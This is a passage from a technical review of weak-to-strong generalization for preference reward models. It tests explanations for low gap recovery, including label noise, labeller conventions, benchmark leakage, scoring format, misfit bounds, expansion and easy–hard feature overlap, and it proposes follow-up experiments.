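Results varied widely, even though every set of labels was equally accurate. If students trained on preference data did well with random errors but badly with a real supervisor's errors, the likely cause would be that they copy the supervisor's errors. If they did badly with both, the cause would be something else, perhaps low salience. The artificial labels should have the same spread of confidence as the real supervisor's, so that the only difference is which examples are mislabeled.

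### Do noisy human labels lower the score?

One might suspect that unreliable test labels hide the student's improvement. This noise doesn't lower PGR, however, if it affects all pairs equally.

Let A be a model's accuracy against the labels that careful people would settle on, and suppose each recorded test label is wrong with probability e, whatever the pair. The model matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so

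measured accuracy = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A) = e + (1 − 2e)A.

Random errors in the test labels change the measured accuracies but not PGR. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a. Subtracting one measured accuracy from another removes the first e and leaves the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e). PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so that factor cancels. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 75%, 77% and 95%, and a fifth of the labels are wrong. The measured accuracies are then 65%, 66.2% and 77%, and PGR is 0.10 whether it is calculated from the true or the measured accuracies.

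Noise does make PGR less certain. In this example, it shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12, but the sampling error stays about the same because the labels don't affect how many pairs two models disagree on. PGR becomes about 1.7 times as uncertain, and researchers would need about 2.8 times as many test pairs to make up for it.

Real label noise is unlikely to be uniform, because people are more consistent about clear cases than about close calls. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice alone records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. It uses agreement between annotators and response time as rough signs of strength, since people often answer faster when their preference is strong. Some people read faster than others, so the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one annotator. In tests with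 simulated choices, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Noise that varies between pairs can lower PGR. Suppose half the test pairs are clear and half are close calls, and the ceiling model beats the supervisor by 10 points on each half. The student gains 1 point on the clear pairs and 5 on the close calls. With perfect labels, its PGR would be 6/20, or 0.30. If 40% of the labels on the close calls are wrong, the differences on that half shrink to a fifth of their true size, and PGR becomes

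(1 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.17.

If the student recovered more of the gap on clear pairs than on pairs that people disagree about, the same noise would raise PGR. So the explanation works only if students recover more of the gap on the disputed pairs. They might, because the supervisor's labels are probably also less certain there and so constrain the student less, but we know of no evidence that they do.

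Researchers could check whether noisy test labels explain the low PGR by collecting several human labels for each test pair, then calculating PGR separately for pairs on which the annotators all agreed and pairs on which they didn't. HelpSteer3 would be convenient for this because it already draws on several annotators. If PGR stayed near 10% on the pairs with full agreement, noisy labels could not explain the result.

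Noise in the training labels can make both the supervisor and the ceiling model worse, and it affects the student only through the supervisor, so it could raise or lower PGR.

### Did the ceiling model learn the labellers' conventions?

The strong ceiling is supposed to represent what the large model already knows about the task. But training on human labels can also teach the model things it did not know, such as how a company told its labellers to treat refusals or how much detail those labellers liked. If the model never learned these conventions in pretraining, weak labels cannot elicit them.

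Suppose the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, and 6 of those points come from conventions that the ceiling model learned from the true labels. Perfect elicitation would recover the other 4 points, for a PGR of 0.40. A student that gained 1 point would have a PGR of only 0.10, but it would have recovered a quarter of the 4 points available.

The supervisor also trained on the labellers' choices, so it can learn their simple conventions and pass them on through its labels. The labellers' conventions can therefore explain the low recovery only where they are too subtle for the supervisor to learn, absent from the student's pretraining and still learnable from the true labels.

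On the language tasks, the largest models did nearly as well with five examples as with full finetuning, so their ceilings mostly reflected knowledge they already had. No such comparison exists for the ChatGPT data.

Public preference data give mixed evidence on whether dataset-specific conventions lower PGR. Large models trained on another dataset's true labels scored 5.22 points lower, on average, than models trained on the test dataset's own labels. Conventions could explain some of that difference, but so could the different prompts and answers. If conventions were lowering PGR, students should also recover more of the gap on an unfamiliar dataset, where the conventions the ceiling model learned no longer help it. The Qwen students did, but the Llama students recovered less. On the Alpaca comparisons, a model trained on labels it had produced beat the same model trained on human labels,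 which suggests that learned conventions contribute little on that dataset.

Researchers could help separate elicitation from learning by training the ceiling model on 100 true labels, then 1,000, then 10,000, and plotting its accuracy. If accuracy levelled off after a few hundred labels, the labels would mostly be drawing out existing knowledge. If it kept climbing, the model would probably be learning something new, and a ceiling model trained on a few hundred labels might be a fairer reference point for elicitation.

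### Are the language results too good?

Weak-to-strong training may recover more on language tasks than on preferences partly because the student saw similar questions during pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data contained questions like those in SciQ, a science benchmark, in some form. A student that has already seen similar questions with their answers can learn to answer them with little help from the weak labels. In that case, the PGR above 50% on language tasks may be unusually high, and the 10% on preferences may be closer to what weak labels can normally achieve.

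The chess results fit this account to some extent. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, but those games record the moves people made, which aren't always the best moves that the puzzles require. With the smallest supervisors, PGR on chess was close to zero.

The image experiment is evidence against the leakage explanation, because its students recovered about half the gap without any labelled examples in pretraining. Leakage should also help with preferences, so it can explain why students recover less there only if the benchmarks leaked much more directly than the preference data did.

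Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, the five-example prompts may make the largest models' knowledge seem easier to elicit than it is, which would weaken the case for a difference in salience.

New language tasks would test this explanation. Researchers could write reading-comprehension questions about passages written after the student was pretrained, and make them hard enough that the ceiling is near 75%, as it was on preferences. If PGR fell towards 10%, much of the contrast between language tasks and preferences would have come from the old benchmarks. If it stayed near 50%, preferences would look unusual even without leakage.

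### Does a single score make the task harder?

An OpenAI reward model scores each answer separately, so it may miss a mistake that comparing the two answers would reveal.

The supervisor and the ceiling model share this format, so the format may lower all three accuracies without lowering PGR. It could hurt the student in particular if it makes the supervisor easier to copy. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.90 that answer A is better than C, and 0.60 that A is better than B. These are odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Because the supervisor computes its probabilities from scores, its odds for B over C must be 9 / 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. A student that fits the labels for A against C and A against B has therefore also learned the supervisor's probability for B over C, without seeing that label.

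Kaufmann and colleagues use similar reasoning to learn more from human preferences of different strengths. In weak-to-strong training, the student would learn more about the supervisor this way, including its mistakes. OpenAI's data could include more than two answers to the same prompt, so this effect may have been present there, though nobody has measured it.

Later results suggest that the format is not the main cause. Le and colleagues' Llama students scored each answer separately and recovered most of the gap on average. In Anthropic's automated search, the student read both answers together, yet the best hand-tuned method recovered only 23%. These studies used different models and data, so the format may still have made some difference. Training the same base models on the same pairs in both formats would show how much, and would be one of the cheaper experiments to run.

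### When does disagreement guarantee improvement?

The disagreement rate sets an upper limit on the student's gain in accuracy. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a lower limit for a different measure of error. They call the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's the misfit. Under their assumptions,

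student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where each error is the average squared difference from the true values. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

Training selects, from all the functions the student can represent, the one closest to the supervisor's outputs. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest, so the misfit between student and supervisor is the amount of error dropped.

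The proof assumes that the outputs are numbers and that training minimises squared error. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. The set is convex when training changes only a final linear layer. Finally, the proof assumes that the set includes the true function and that there is enough data for the student to find the best fit. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite data and a student that can only approximate the true function, which adds error terms to the bound.

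They tested the relationship on synthetic data, properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews of public services. The gain was usually close to the misfit. In one variation, the networks had very little data for learning representations, and the smaller network learned better ones than the larger network. Misfit then corresponded to a loss instead of a gain. A student therefore needs better representations than its supervisor to improve on it, and being larger doesn't guarantee that.

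If the theorem applied to preferences, a small gain would imply a small misfit, meaning that the student fitted its supervisor closely, which would suggest copying. If the misfit were large, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be wrong. The most interesting possibility is that the student can't represent the true preferences with its features, which would be consistent with low salience or with conventions that only the ceiling model learned.

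The theorem concerns squared error rather than accuracy, so a student can disagree with its supervisor on 10% of pairs and gain only 1 point without contradicting it. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that in classification the type of disagreement may matter as well as the amount. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, which covers classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by combining several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. OpenAI finetuned a single student, probably in all its layers, so neither result applies directly to its experiment.

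We know of no test of this relationship on preferences, but one would be fairly easy to run. If researchers trained only a linear scoring layer on a frozen student, the difference between two answers' scores would be a linear function of the trained weights, so the convexity assumption would hold. They could fit this layer to the supervisor's score differences and compare the gain with the misfit. The true values would have to show how much better one answer is, as graded ratings do, because a plain choice shows only which answer is better.

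### Which mistakes can the student correct?

A supervisor might mislabel a movie review but label many of its paraphrases correctly. A student that gives the same answer to a review and its paraphrases can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, which makes it fit the supervisor's labels less well. Lang and colleagues call this link between wrongly and correctly labelled examples expansion, and they prove that enough of it lets a student correct its supervisor.

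The theory also covers examples that the supervisor leaves unlabelled. In an experiment on movie reviews, the supervisor was a rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and gave no label when the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier built on a pretrained language model.

| True label | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's error on reviews the rule labelled | Student's error on reviews it left unlabelled |
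|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on the unlabelled reviews, none of which it had trained on. The errors reported for the student are the worst from five training runs.

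The theory suggests that whether a student can recover from its supervisor's mistakes about preferences depends on why the supervisor made them. If a small reward model chooses a bad answer for its length, a shorter version of the same answer may get the correct label, and the student can learn from the contrast. If the small model chooses the bad answer because it can't follow the reasoning, rewording will rarely help, and the student will find few similar answers with correct labels.

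Close calls create a further difficulty, because a small change in wording may change the student's choice. Let α be the supervisor's error rate, r the share of examples where some paraphrase changes the student's answer, and c the amount of expansion. Under some further conditions, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ disagreement + [2α / (1 − 2α)] × r + α(1 − 1.5c).

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 35% of pairs and the student disagrees with it on 10%. If no paraphrase ever changes the student's answer, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the expansion c exceeds 0.19. If some paraphrase changes the answer on 10% of pairs, c must exceed 0.63. At 20%, c must exceed 1.08, which is more than the expansion in either row of the table.

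These calculations don't yet explain the contrast with language tasks, where the weakest supervisors also made many mistakes and students still improved a lot. The bound gives conditions that guarantee improvement, but students can improve without meeting them. It would help explain the contrast only if preferences had less expansion, or more answers that change with the wording, than language tasks do.

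We know of no measurement of either quantity on preference pairs. Researchers could reword the answers and record how often the supervisor and the student change their choices. They would have to make sure the rewording didn't change which answer people prefer, which is harder than with movie reviews because rewording can change the tone or length that people were judging.

### Do easy comparisons teach the student about hard ones?

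*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on Lang and colleagues' theory and examines which training examples help a student outperform its supervisor. It distinguishes easy features, which both models can use, from hard features, which only the student can use. The most useful examples contain both, and the paper calls the share of such examples the overlap density. The supervisor usually labels these examples correctly because of the easy features, and the student can learn which hard features go with those labels. The student can then judge examples that have only hard features, where the supervisor is unreliable.

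An invented example shows how this could work for preferences. In half of 1,000 pairs, one answer is obviously off topic, and the supervisor is right on 80% of them. In the other half, the answers differ only in the quality of their reasoning, and the supervisor guesses, so it gets 650 pairs right in total. If the student matches the supervisor on the first half and learns to recognise good reasoning well enough to be right on 70% of the second, it gets 750 right. Whether it can learn this depends on how many of the off-topic answers are also badly reasoned.

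In a synthetic experiment, Shin and colleagues varied the share of overlapping examples. With very few overlapping examples, the student had trouble learning the hard features and could do worse on the easy ones. As the share grew, the student's accuracy rose steeply and then approached that of a model trained on true labels.

Preference data may have little useful overlap between easy and hard features. Two answers from capable chatbots may seldom differ in obvious ways, and easy and hard features can point in opposite directions, as when a long, polished answer contains a serious mistake. A weak supervisor may prefer that answer, and its label would then teach the student to treat the mistake as a good sign. Such conflicts would break Shin and colleagues' assumption that the supervisor is mostly right whenever easy features are present.

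Shin and colleagues' method for finding overlap needs no true labels, so researchers could try it on preference pairs. It treats the examples the supervisor is least confident about as having only hard features. From the remaining examples, it selects those whose representations are most similar to the hard ones. The overlap density method from Anthropic's automated search also chose pairs by other criteria, so its high score doesn't show that overlap as Shin and colleagues define it was responsible.

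In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy examples, all correctly labeled. Chess models trained on easy puzzles did well on the full test set, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before finetuning. On the language tasks, large models trained this way often performed well. Training on easy examples therefore worked better on the tasks where small supervisors also produced better students.

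The same experiment on preferences would separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having too few useful examples. Researchers could train a large reward model on the true labels of pairs that small reward models get right, then test it on pairs those models get wrong. If it did badly, the supervisor's mistakes could not be the cause, because all the training labels would be correct. Some of the test pairs will have doubtful human labels, so the test should use only pairs on which several annotators agree.
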